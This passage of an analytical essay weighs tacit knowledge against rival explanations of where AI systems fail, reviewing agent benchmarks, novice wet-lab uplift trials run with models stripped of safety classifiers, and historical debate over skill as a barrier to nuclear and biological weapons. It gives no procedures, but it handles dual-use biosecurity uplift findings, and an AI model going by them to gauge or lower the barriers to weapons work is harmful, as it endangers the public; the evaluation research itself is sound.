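The same report allows a rough test of the multiplication rule. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. If every hour carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, doubling the length would square the success rate, and 46% would become 21%. In March the rates were 23% and 13%, and squaring 23% gives 5%. So success falls as tasks get longer, but much less than the rule predicts. One reason may be that agents repair many of their mistakes. Another may be that some tasks are nearly hopeless and others easy, whatever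 their length, in which case tacitness or one of the other predictors could explain the difference. Researchers may also choose more carefully which long tasks to delegate. OpenAI warns that a change in what people delegate could explain some of the improvement since March.

OpenAI's researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers interviewed said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. This is some evidence against Collins's account, which predicts that choosing a promising idea will be among the last things machines learn, though it is unclear from "helped" how much of the choosing Codex did.

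### Research judgement with an answer key

GeneBench-Pro, a benchmark from OpenAI, uses simulated data to make research judgement easy to score. Each of its 129 problems gives an agent a messy biological dataset, a little background and a quantity to estimate. The agent has to decide what to exclude, which method to use and when to revise an earlier decision. Because the designers generated the data, they know which conclusion it supports, so a program can mark the answer.

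The designers also tried to make the mark depend on judgement, not taste. They checked that reasonable differences in approach led to an acceptable answer and that plausible mistakes didn't. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the problems and estimated that a typical one would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026).

In June 2026 the best score was 31.5%, by GPT-5.6 Sol in its more expensive Pro mode. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes a gap "between noticing and acting". The models would notice a problem in the data and then continue with an analysis that assumed the data was fine. Stronger models were better mainly at acting on the problems they noticed. GPT-6 Astra's empty answers look like the same mistake, since it detected that the runs had failed but drew the wrong conclusion.

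This seems at first to strongly support tacitness as the predictor. The problems are easy to score and the methods are all standard in the literature, but the agents lack a sense of when to use them. OpenAI compares this gap to the difference between experts and novices. One reviewer, Lex Flagel, thought most agents failed because they weren't cautious enough about irregularities in the data.

But the problems are also long, and an early mistake spoils everything after it. If a problem required six correct decisions and an agent got each one right 81% of the time, it would succeed 28% of the time, almost exactly GPT-5.6 Sol's score in its ordinary mode. The benchmark can't rule out compounding errors as the explanation, because it was designed so that agents would go wrong at several different points. That is sensible for testing a whole analysis, but it meant avoiding problems with a single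 very hard step, the pattern that would most clearly suggest a missing piece of knowledge.

Context may matter too. Another reviewer, Cyrillus Tan, remarked that the wording of a problem can greatly affect which analyses seem permissible. An experiment could separate these possibilities by starting the agent at each decision with all the earlier ones already made correctly. Length would be the problem if the agent then chose well nearly every time, but a poor explanation if it kept choosing badly at the points where experts rely on experience.

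If ease of scoring predicts where models fail, scores should rise quickly when a program can mark judgement, because developers can generate thousands of similar problems for models to practise on. On this benchmark, scores rose from 4.9% for GPT-5.2 to 28.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI thought in June that models might nearly master it by the end of the year. Near mastery would show that practice can teach this sort of judgement when somebody has built an answer key, which real data don't come with.

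### Beginners and experienced workers

Economists have tried a very different test by looking at who loses work. If AI is good at what people learn from books and bad at what they learn on the job, it should replace beginners first.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found this pattern in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed ones, after adjusting for changes that affected each firm as a whole. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do the work and not just to help with it.

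Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggest that AI replaces the codified knowledge young workers bring from college more easily than the tacit knowledge that comes with experience, but they didn't rate how much tacit knowledge any job requires. Young workers also do shorter tasks, and their work is easier to check because a senior colleague has to check it anyway. Firms that expect to need fewer staff often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone, which would reduce young people's employment first even if AI did everyone's job equally well. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom also hurt the software industry at about the same time, although the controls for each firm should remove part of that effect.

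Wages allow a somewhat better test. In a 2026 article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, J. Scott Davis measured the pay gap between experienced workers and beginners in each occupation. Among occupations exposed to AI, wages had done better where this gap was large and worse where it was small. Davis took this to mean that AI substitutes for book learning and complements experience.

The pay gap at least varies between occupations, as tacitness should, but it reflects more than unwritten skill. Experienced people earn more partly because they manage others, bring in clients or have a licence, and an AI system may be unable to replace them for reasons unrelated to what it knows.

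In an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant helped the newest customer-support agents most, perhaps by passing on the best agents' unwritten habits. If so, experience would be worth less in that job. Employers might then hire more beginners, because they would be nearly as good as experienced agents, or fewer, because each could handle more customers. We can't use employment figures to work out which tasks AI fails at unless we know how employers responded and why.

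### A study that could settle it

None of this evidence compares tacitness with its rivals on tasks chosen for the purpose. A good study would start with perhaps 160 computer tasks, 40 of each of these kinds:

- Short and explicit, such as converting a table of dates to another calendar.
- Long and explicit, such as reconciling a year of accounts by published rules.
- Short and tacit, such as guessing which of two headlines a particular editor will choose.
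- Long and tacit, such as planning a season for a small-town theatre.

The researchers would measure each task's length as the time it takes someone who already does the job well. They would rate its tacitness by counting the steps at which competent outsiders got stuck when they had the full record but nobody to ask. Other people would rate how easy the result was to check, how many examples of such work were public, how much information the agent would get, and how much the task depended on pictures or sound. The researchers would publish all these ratings before giving the tasks to any model.

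They could then fit an equation of this kind to the results:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b₁T + b₂ ln L + b₃C + b₄D + b₅K + b₆I

P is the chance of success, T is tacitness, L is length, and C, D, K and I stand for ease of checking, data, context and non-text input. The left side turns a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit, so that the effects can be added together. A negative b₁ would mean that AI systems succeed less often on more tacit tasks even when the other variables are equal. But the better test is whether including T makes the equation more accurate at predicting the failures of next year's models on new tasks.

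The study would need a fairly large number of tasks. With 80 tasks at each level of tacitness and success rates near 50%, chance alone would typically shift the difference between the two groups by about 8 percentage points. The researchers could reliably detect a real difference of 22 points, but would need about 400 tasks in each group to detect one of 10 points. Running a model many times on the same task wouldn't remove the need for more tasks, because the tasks themselves vary.

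Changing the tasks would show why agents fail more convincingly than any equation could. For instance, if an agent fails because a task is long, it should do much better when someone splits the task into pieces and checks each one.

| Suspected cause | Change to the task | What should happen if the suspicion is right |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Start the agent at each step with the earlier steps done correctly | It succeeds at nearly every step |
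| Hard to check | Give it a reliable test to run as often as it likes | It finds and fixes its mistakes |
| Few examples | Train it on many more finished examples | Success rises with the number of examples |
| Missing context | Open the existing files and emails to it | It uses them and succeeds |
| Pictures or sound | Describe in words what a person would see or hear | The difficulty disappears |
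| Relational tacit knowledge | Have an insider write down what the outsiders got stuck on | The new notes help where the existing files didn't |
| Collective tacit knowledge | Give it an insider's notes from this year or from three years ago | Even the new notes help only partly, and the old ones help less |

Several of these changes might help with the same task, since an agent can lack both context and a way to check its work. The researchers would therefore need to test the changes in combination on at least some tasks. The theatre would be a particularly good case. The agent might have the accounts, the reviews and the manager's notes on every past season, and make each decision with the earlier ones settled, yet still choose plays that nobody in the town wanted to see. Someone who had lived there for years might be able to predict the empty seats. If the resident could do this reliably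 for plays chosen in advance, and the agent could not, Collins would have the evidence for collective tacit knowledge that existing benchmarks don't provide.

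## Controlled trials with novices in the laboratory

A model may answer questions about laboratory work as well as a virologist and still be of little use to someone carrying out an experiment. The most direct way to test whether it helps is to give it to beginners in a laboratory and count how many get the experiment to work. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with the internet alone.

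### Eight weeks with nobody to ask

The largest trial of this kind ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in a wet lab (a laboratory for handling liquids, cells and other physical samples). Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, organised the trial, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects.

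Everyone first took a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which normally block some questions about biology. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA (known as molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The middle three were the "core" tasks, and the main question was how many people would complete all three. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no method. They had to find one, choose materials from a stock list that included irrelevant items, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked.

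The participants knew whether they had AI, but the scientists who measured their samples did not. Each participant had a pseudonym such as "Wise Wolf", and two couriers mixed the groups' samples together before handing them over.

Participants could not ask a scientist for technical help, and they could read discussion forums but not post on them. The internet group had most of the written and recorded sources but no one to learn from, so its success rate is a rough measure of how tacit each task is. The measure is rough because a novice can fail for other reasons, such as running out of time or not understanding a paper that any biologist could follow.

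### Four successes against five

Four of the 77 people with models completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). On the main measure, then, AI made no detectable difference. The results for single tasks, from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, look slightly better for the models:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet alone |
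|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Active Site points out that a participant's chance of completing all three core tasks is the product of their chances on each task, so one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes would have put the group with models ahead.

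The successes were concentrated in a few participants. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt the virus, so the 12% of the internet group who produced one had already passed two of the three core tasks. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at the other two, about 2% of the group (18% of 12%) would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. A few people were evidently good at all three tasks, and because there were so few, the comparison between groups depended heavily on which group they happened to be assigned to.

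Hong and colleagues had assumed that far more people would finish, about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the group with models. A trial of this size would very probably have detected that difference. Because so few people finished, it could easily have missed a real benefit. If models had raised the true success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the increase, and a 73% chance if they had raised it to about 17%. The trial is therefore decent evidence against an enormous effect on the main measure, but models could plausibly have doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it.

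Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models might therefore have lowered the success rate, but the estimated probability that they raised it is about 86%. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the main result turned out to be uninformative, which is a reason to trust it a little less.

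They also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps, all but the last step of cloning. These results are not independent, because the same people appear at every step and anyone who starts a task sooner is likely to be ahead at all the later steps. They do suggest that models helped people get started and get further, even when they didn't finish.

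### The task that was supposed to need a mentor

In the internet group, 55.3% of participants managed to grow cells, far more than Hong and colleagues had expected. In the group with models, 68.8% did. A believer in tacit knowledge would have picked this task as the hard one, because beginners traditionally learn it beside an experienced person who shows them how to keep everything sterile and how to tell by eye whether cells are healthy.

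The expectation that this task would be hard was wrong, but it came before the results, so it avoids the circular reasoning that spoils many claims about tacitness. The knowledge may already have been on record, and people had only assumed that it had to be learned from a mentor. Or it may be tacit but quick to acquire through practice, since participants had eight weeks and unlimited attempts, and could see whether their cells survived. Both explanations could be true, and the trial can't separate them.

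The novices' ratings support the first. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration may convey sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than a text conversation does. The novice knife makers in Sheffield likewise learned much of a manual craft through a screen. Since recordings count as part of the record, a skill that beginners can pick up from a video is not very tacit, even if it is hard to describe in words.

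The ranking is a little unfair to AI because participants could choose from many models, which may have split the credit. The models may still have helped. Both groups had YouTube, and the people who also had models grew their cells successfully about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. They also succeeded more often, but if the models had made no difference, chance would still have produced a gap at least this large in their favour about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

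Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider, at 79.7% against 62.5%, and it did meet that standard. But leaving out absentees can undo the balance that random assignment created, for example if struggling participants stayed away more often in one group than in the other. The improvement in growing cells is probably real, but it is the best of several results, and the best of several tends to overstate the true effect.

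Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, and neither did those who uploaded more pictures. This makes it hard to give the models much credit or blame. Heavy users may also have turned to the models more because they were struggling. Forty per cent of the group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph seems the natural way to ask whether cells look healthy. By the end of the study, participants with models thought them less useful than they had in week two, while those without models had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

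### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known to anyone outside the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the answers of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. These are the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks:

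| | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts ranked between the other two groups in accuracy, so the groups that knew more about the work made worse predictions. The groups are small, and Parry and colleagues call the differences somewhat noisy, but the same order appeared in more than three quarters of their random resamples of the data.

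The virologists' biggest mistake was expecting 30% of novices to succeed without AI, using only the internet, which was more than four times the true figure. One plausible reason is that experts don't notice much of what they know. A virologist who has done this work for 15 years may imagine a beginner who lacks only the facts. If so, relational tacit knowledge caused trouble in the forecast, just as it does in published methods. A more mundane explanation is that the virologists pictured an ordinary laboratory, where a beginner gets at least a method and the right materials.

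The virologists were furthest off in forecasting the success rates themselves, but not in forecasting how much AI would help. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling and the whole sample's imply more than that. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of the core tasks gives 1.32. The interval around that estimate runs from 0.69 to 2.35, which also includes the superforecasters' doubling, so the result is only weak evidence that the virologists forecast the effect better.

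Scientists therefore overestimated how hard novices would find growing cells and underestimated how hard they would find the whole sequence. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to rate tasks for tacitness by asking experts.

The result slightly changed some people's estimates of risk. Parry and colleagues had also asked for the probability of a very large disease outbreak in 2028 caused by people, whether by accident or on purpose. Among those who answered a second survey after learning the result, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues then asked them what would happen if somebody repeated the trial with newer models, and the median forecast for the group with models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

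The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. The forecasters probably agreed so closely because they had just seen the 2025 result and one another's predictions. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of how predictable a second trial would be.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

A smaller laboratory study was more favourable to AI. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a wet lab. All ten had the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1, an earlier model than those in the Active Site trial. They were asked to carry out a common three-day procedure with bacteria. Three of the five with o1 completed it on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without.

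With only ten people, this result means very little. If o1 had made no difference, chance would still have given its users a lead at least this large about a quarter of the time. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for statistical significance and present it as a trial run. The final tally is also uncertain. After two attempts, four of the five people using o1 had succeeded. The researchers report three successes among the five people without AI, but they describe only two, one on the first attempt and one on the second.

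An expert also gave participants brief help when they got stuck, so that they could continue. This was humane and useful for learning where people get stuck, but it makes the comparison less clear, because a little advice from someone who knows is what the laser builders of 1971 had needed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues made the study's most interesting observation while preparing for it. They first had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT with audio and video input and output. Its instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. Presumably many machines have such a button, and only a careful check of the video would have shown that this one didn't. This is the kind of mistake to expect where relational knowledge is missing. Switching to o1, which could search the internet at length before answering, seemed to solve the problem. If so, the missing detail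 may have been in a manual.

The volunteers also found the audio and video distracting and mostly went back to text. This seems at odds with the popularity of YouTube in the Active Site trial. Perhaps people want to watch someone who can do the task, and a talking chatbot doesn't offer that.

### Much larger gains at a desk

AI helped novices far more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. The company Scale AI and SecureBio collaborated on the study. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually worked on one longer problem each. The longest problem had a 13-hour limit.

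Participants with models were "4.16 times more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds (right answers per wrong answer), not of success rates. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so people with models were right roughly three and a half times as often. Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible.

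Tacit knowledge may not explain all of the difference between the ratio of 3.5 at the desk and 1.4 at the bench. The two studies used similar models from around the same time, which makes them easier to compare, but they differed in the people, the tasks, the scoring and the length of the work. The ratio also can't rise as high where beginners already do well without AI. If 55% of people can grow cells without AI, no model could multiply that rate by more than about 1.8.

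On one problem set in the desk study, participants scored 53% with models and 58% without, a difference that was not significant. They had been given the key scientific paper at the start, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. Much of the models' benefit on other sets may therefore have come from finding explicit knowledge that a novice would not have known to look for. However, the set with the supplied paper had other problems, including a missing section in the human participants' instructions and some refusals by the models.

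Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, a model alone scored 49%, while people using models scored 25%. These participants weren't very good at elicitation, which is researchers' term for getting a model to perform as well as it can. Some probably asked badly, and others probably got the right answer and rejected it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

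The same loss could have occurred in the Active Site trial. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, notes in a post for METR (2026) that a trial like this measures the model's ability combined with the participants' ability to use it. A disappointing result could come from either. Deferring to the model also helps only when the model is right, and a beginner at a bench has few ways to tell whether it is.

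### Wrong plans that looked like clumsy hands

Many people read the Active Site result as evidence that tacit knowledge matters, because the models had the facts but the novices lacked the manual skill to make much use of them. The results for molecular cloning seemed to support this. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct, but only 12 people went on to succeed. If 56 people had the right plan, then 44 of them must have failed because of serious problems at the bench.

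Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked whether those 56 people really had the right plan. They and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Choosing the materials for this task requires no manual skill. A person or a program can work out the correct choice on a computer from information that every participant had.

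Many of the 56 turned out to have requested several alternatives, of which the correct ones were only a part. That was enough for the original analysis to count the request as correct. But the notebooks recorded what people had actually used in their last attempt, and it was often something else. The recount looks like this:

| Stage of the cloning task | People with models |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
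| Requested materials | 60 |
| Originally counted as choosing correctly | 56 |
| Used a correct choice in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a method that could have worked | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 44 people who had seemed to fail because of poor manual skill, 27 (61%) had been following a plan that could not have worked, however skillfully they carried it out.

The success rate for the manual step is 12 out of 56 (21%) if everyone in the original count had a fair chance, but 12 out of 29 (41%) among people whose plan could have worked.

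The higher figure may be too high because the 29 people were not a random sample of the group. They had worked out which materials belonged together, or had got a model to identify them, and people who plan carefully may well also be careful at the bench. The others might have done worse at the manual work even with the right plan, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate "could be as high as 41%". A smaller effect may run the other way. The recount uses each person's last attempt, so some of the 29 may have corrected their plan late and had little time left to practise the manual part.

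We can estimate roughly how many successes the bad plans prevented. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had been given a workable plan. If those with wrong plans would have failed at the bench anyway, the number of successes stays at 12. If they would have done as well as the other 29, it rises to about 25. Fixing this step would therefore have left the group's success rate somewhere between 16% and 32%. The range is wide because we don't know how much hand skill mattered.

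The recount also doesn't show by itself that the models led to more wrong choices than the internet did. The 41% describes only people who had models, and the internet group must have made wrong choices too. Hong and colleagues found that people with models submitted their first requests sooner but asked for correct materials about as often as the internet group. They counted correctness in the generous way, so the comparison is weaker than it looks. Still, it suggests that the models mostly helped people reach a plan faster without improving the plan.

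The conversations do show that the models frequently gave wrong advice. The original paper had already reported that they often gave incorrect answers for this task, but usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. This pattern is almost the opposite of what the tacit-knowledge argument predicts, because novices with models did comparatively well on the task that people normally learn from a mentor and badly on the one with a large step that needs only information and reasoning.

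Ease of scoring, the rival predictor, doesn't explain the 2025 failure either, because a program could have checked the choice of materials. It does better at predicting what would improve next.

Wrong advice can't explain all the failures. Seventeen of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and 17 others never requested materials. On one of the other core tasks, only 18% of the group with models succeeded. The main result required completing all three tasks, so perfect advice on cloning could not have raised it above 18% unless the time saved had also helped people with the other two. That limit is well below the 27% that the median forecaster had expected.

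### Newer models, older result

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Participants received two of these, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only in the last weeks. By late 2026, all the models in the trial were badly out of date.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that had misled participants. The older models also handled low-quality prompts much worse, which matters at least as much because beginners write many of them. A beginner may leave out the one fact the answer depends on, just as someone who knows that fact may not think to mention it. Using a model takes less skill if it asks for the missing fact or looks it up.

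They therefore expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. That seems likely for tasks where a wrong plan caused much of the difficulty. But their finding is about the quality of the advice, not how often people succeed with it. A better plan would get more novices to the manual step, where up to 41% succeeded in 2025 and the true figure for an average participant may be much lower.

The newer models' remaining weaknesses may be closer to what Collins would predict. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a written test of reasoning about laboratory methods, found that models were better at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence than at guessing which approach an expert would consider the most likely or the best. The test's developers based this description on an informal review of the failures, so it has the usual weakness of tacitness ratings made after the event.

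## The dispute over tacit knowledge as a barrier to weapons

The trials with novices attracted attention partly because of a reassuring argument that building a nuclear or biological weapon takes skill nobody has written down, and that an AI system that learned from writing therefore can't be much help. Sociologists and political scientists had collected evidence about such skill long before chatbots existed. Since late 2025, some biosecurity researchers have replied that safety assessments take for granted that building these weapons requires it.

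General assessments don't settle the dispute. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the evidence on biological risk "limited and contested". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems can provide "some kinds of 'tacit knowledge'", but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, counts limited tacit knowledge as a significant barrier for non-experts. The last two statements can both be true if AI supplies one kind of tacit knowledge and non-experts lack another. Much of the dispute similarly arises because people mean different kinds of tacit knowledge, though some of it is about facts.

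### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, challenged the belief that nuclear weapons can't be uninvented. They argued that if design stopped for perhaps two generations, much of the skill would die with the people who had it. Anyone who wanted the weapons again would have to reinvent much of what the surviving documents leave out.

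The full article, which MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996), uses three kinds of evidence. The first is the history of the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because he thought designing the bomb would be easy once the material was available. An early plan provided for 43 people, five of them secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, partly because practical work that had looked simple turned out to be hard.

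Theory was not enough at Los Alamos, but this is weak evidence about tacit knowledge in particular, because the people there were solving problems for the first time. They lacked explicit knowledge as well as tacit knowledge, and once they had solved a problem they could often write down the answer.

The second kind of evidence is better. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories, who said that designers still relied heavily on judgement, even with computer models. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee had tried to put all this knowledge into a classified textbook and failed because it was "too dynamic". Younger designers took their results to senior ones for review, so the judgement belonged partly to the group and was largely collective in Collins's terms.

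The interviewees also had reason to make their work sound hard to teach. Some of their testimony came from a campaign against a ban on nuclear testing, and the case for more tests was stronger if designers could keep their skills only by testing. MacKenzie admits this, and adds that these designers worked on highly refined weapons, for which experience probably matters most.

The third kind is the record of countries that tried to copy an existing design. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet scientists took four years to reproduce it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. But they also had to build an industry to produce the fissile material, in a country the war had devastated, so nobody can say how much of the four years was due to missing skill.

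Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, describes a case without that problem. When the United States opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, its designers had all the explicit knowledge from Los Alamos, and their first two tests failed. The comparison is weakened because they deliberately tried designs and materials unlike those of Los Alamos, and they might have done much better by copying an existing design.

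MacKenzie and Spinardi called their evidence "not conclusive". Later programmes learn from earlier ones how hard the task is, and they can borrow skills from civilian industry. In a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the two researchers also conceded that their research did not rule out a cruder weapon made by people willing to take short cuts. A lack of tacit knowledge had evidently not stopped the five countries besides the United States that had tested nuclear weapons by 1995, or the three more that observers credited with the ability to build them.

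Dennis concludes, it seems rightly, that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it altogether. The delay still gives governments time to notice and respond. This conclusion also fits the original argument about disarmament, which requires only that reinvention be slow. Accordingly, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one part of making disarmament hard to reverse, alongside changes in materials, institutions and governance.

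### Missing skill or bad management?

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, made the corresponding case for biology. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that a programme's success depends on "intangible factors" such as how it organises and manages its work, and that secrecy worsens organisational and managerial problems by keeping people from sharing what they know. In her 2014 book of the same name, she drew on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, and identified lack of access to specialised knowledge as the greatest barrier, partly because living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them.

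According to New Books Network, Kathleen Vogel's 2012 book *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* is a close study of how American analysts inside and outside government assess such threats. Its cases include a Soviet weapons programme, the supposed mobile weapons laboratories in Iraq and two experiments in synthetic genomics. Vogel advises analysts to combine technical data with an understanding of the people and organisations involved. If she is right, an analyst who counts only equipment and publications will tend to overestimate what a programme can do. Her criticism of that method would hold even if tacit knowledge turned out to matter less than she thinks.

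A programme can have skilled people and still fail because it is badly run, which is a difficulty for Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated this with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*. The political scientist Jacques Hymans complained that she had never clearly defined success. He also asked how the Soviet programme had accomplished anything if its structure was as bad as she claimed. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, thought such a badly run programme was a poor test of what a technology makes possible.

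She replied that success meant a working weapon capable of causing mass casualties, a definition she had put in a footnote. By that standard the American and Soviet programmes succeeded, while those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo failed. In her account all five had serious organisational faults, so the mere presence of such faults can't explain why two succeeded. The two successful programmes had much more expertise, which supports her view that knowledge matters. But they also had far more money and people, and five cases are too few to separate the effects of these advantages.

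Her theory is also flexible. It has three groups of factors inside a programme and five outside it, and she holds that they have more effect together than separately. With eight factors and five programmes, some combination will fit almost any set of outcomes. When Hymans pressed her on the Soviet achievements, she answered that some directors and politicians had overcome the system's faults. That may be true, but it helps with a forecast only if someone can identify such people before the outcome is known.

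The best evidence for missing skill comes from transfers of work between sites and teams. In the same debate, Philip Egert, a reviewer who studies science and technology, recalled that both superpowers suffered long delays and repeated failures in such transfers. The new site presumably had the documents and answered to the same leadership, so neither secrecy from outsiders nor a change of management easily explains the trouble. The laser builders had a similar experience when they had the papers but could not get a beam. Different buildings and equipment could still account for part of the trouble at the new sites.

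These cases are weak evidence about individuals. Four of the five programmes belonged to states, and the fifth belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees operated more like a state than most terrorist groups do. Someone working alone has no rival departments or frightened subordinates, but also has no colleagues to learn from. People worried about AI mainly ask whether a model could partly replace those colleagues, which no twentieth-century programme could have tested.

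She also did not regard the barrier as sufficient protection. Montgomery suggested that if these weapons are so difficult to make, governments might do better to let their enemies waste effort on them. She rejected the idea because what is unachievable in one setting may be achievable in another.

### What one success can prove

The RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) most directly challenges the reassuring argument. Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments have relied on tacit knowledge as a barrier and on inadequate tests, and may have created a false sense of security. Their evidence is one case study, earlier efforts to document laboratory work, and conversations with three AI models from 2024.

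The case study concerns a violent extremist with no scientific training who taught himself a demanding piece of chemistry, mostly from the internet. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on the paper, stresses that besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives and deal with unexpected problems. This one case shows that such work is possible without an apprenticeship.

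Case studies of successful projects can't show how often untrained people succeed. If one in 500 people who attempt a project of this kind completes it, 2,000 attempts would produce about four successes. Eighty attempts would produce the same number if the rate were one in 20. People who give up early rarely become case studies, so a researcher who studied only the successes couldn't tell which rate was right.

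A low success rate is not necessarily reassuring, however, because the number of successes also depends on how many people try, and one success could be a catastrophe. Brent and McKelvey therefore don't need to show that the typical beginner would succeed. But the man in their case study had no AI, so they need some idea of the success rate to support the claim in their title that AI has increased the risk.

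According to the commentary, Brent and McKelvey bridge the gap between chemistry and biology by comparing how complex the two kinds of work are. But complex work doesn't necessarily depend on tacit knowledge. A multinational company's tax return is extremely complex, yet nearly all the rules for filling it in are in print. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would object that living material behaves less predictably than chemicals do. That objection is about how much handling skill the work needs and has little to do with the number of steps.

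Brent and McKelvey judged the guidance the models gave in conversation to be accurate, which shows that the models could talk about the work. In Collins's terms, this is interactional expertise, and it does not establish what a reader could do with the advice. The novice trials tested that more directly, though on different tasks, and the largest found no clear benefit.

Their broader proposal is to break tacit knowledge into separate capabilities and ask whether a model can give useful guidance on each. This is a sensible way to find relational knowledge, because it forces people to say what they had left out. It could mislead if the list contained only what its compilers could put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* describes a definition in the paper under which knowledge stops being tacit once somebody expresses it. By that definition, whatever a model explains was never part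 of the barrier, and the list omits any knowledge that nobody can express. A model could then get full marks without anyone learning whether the omitted knowledge matters.

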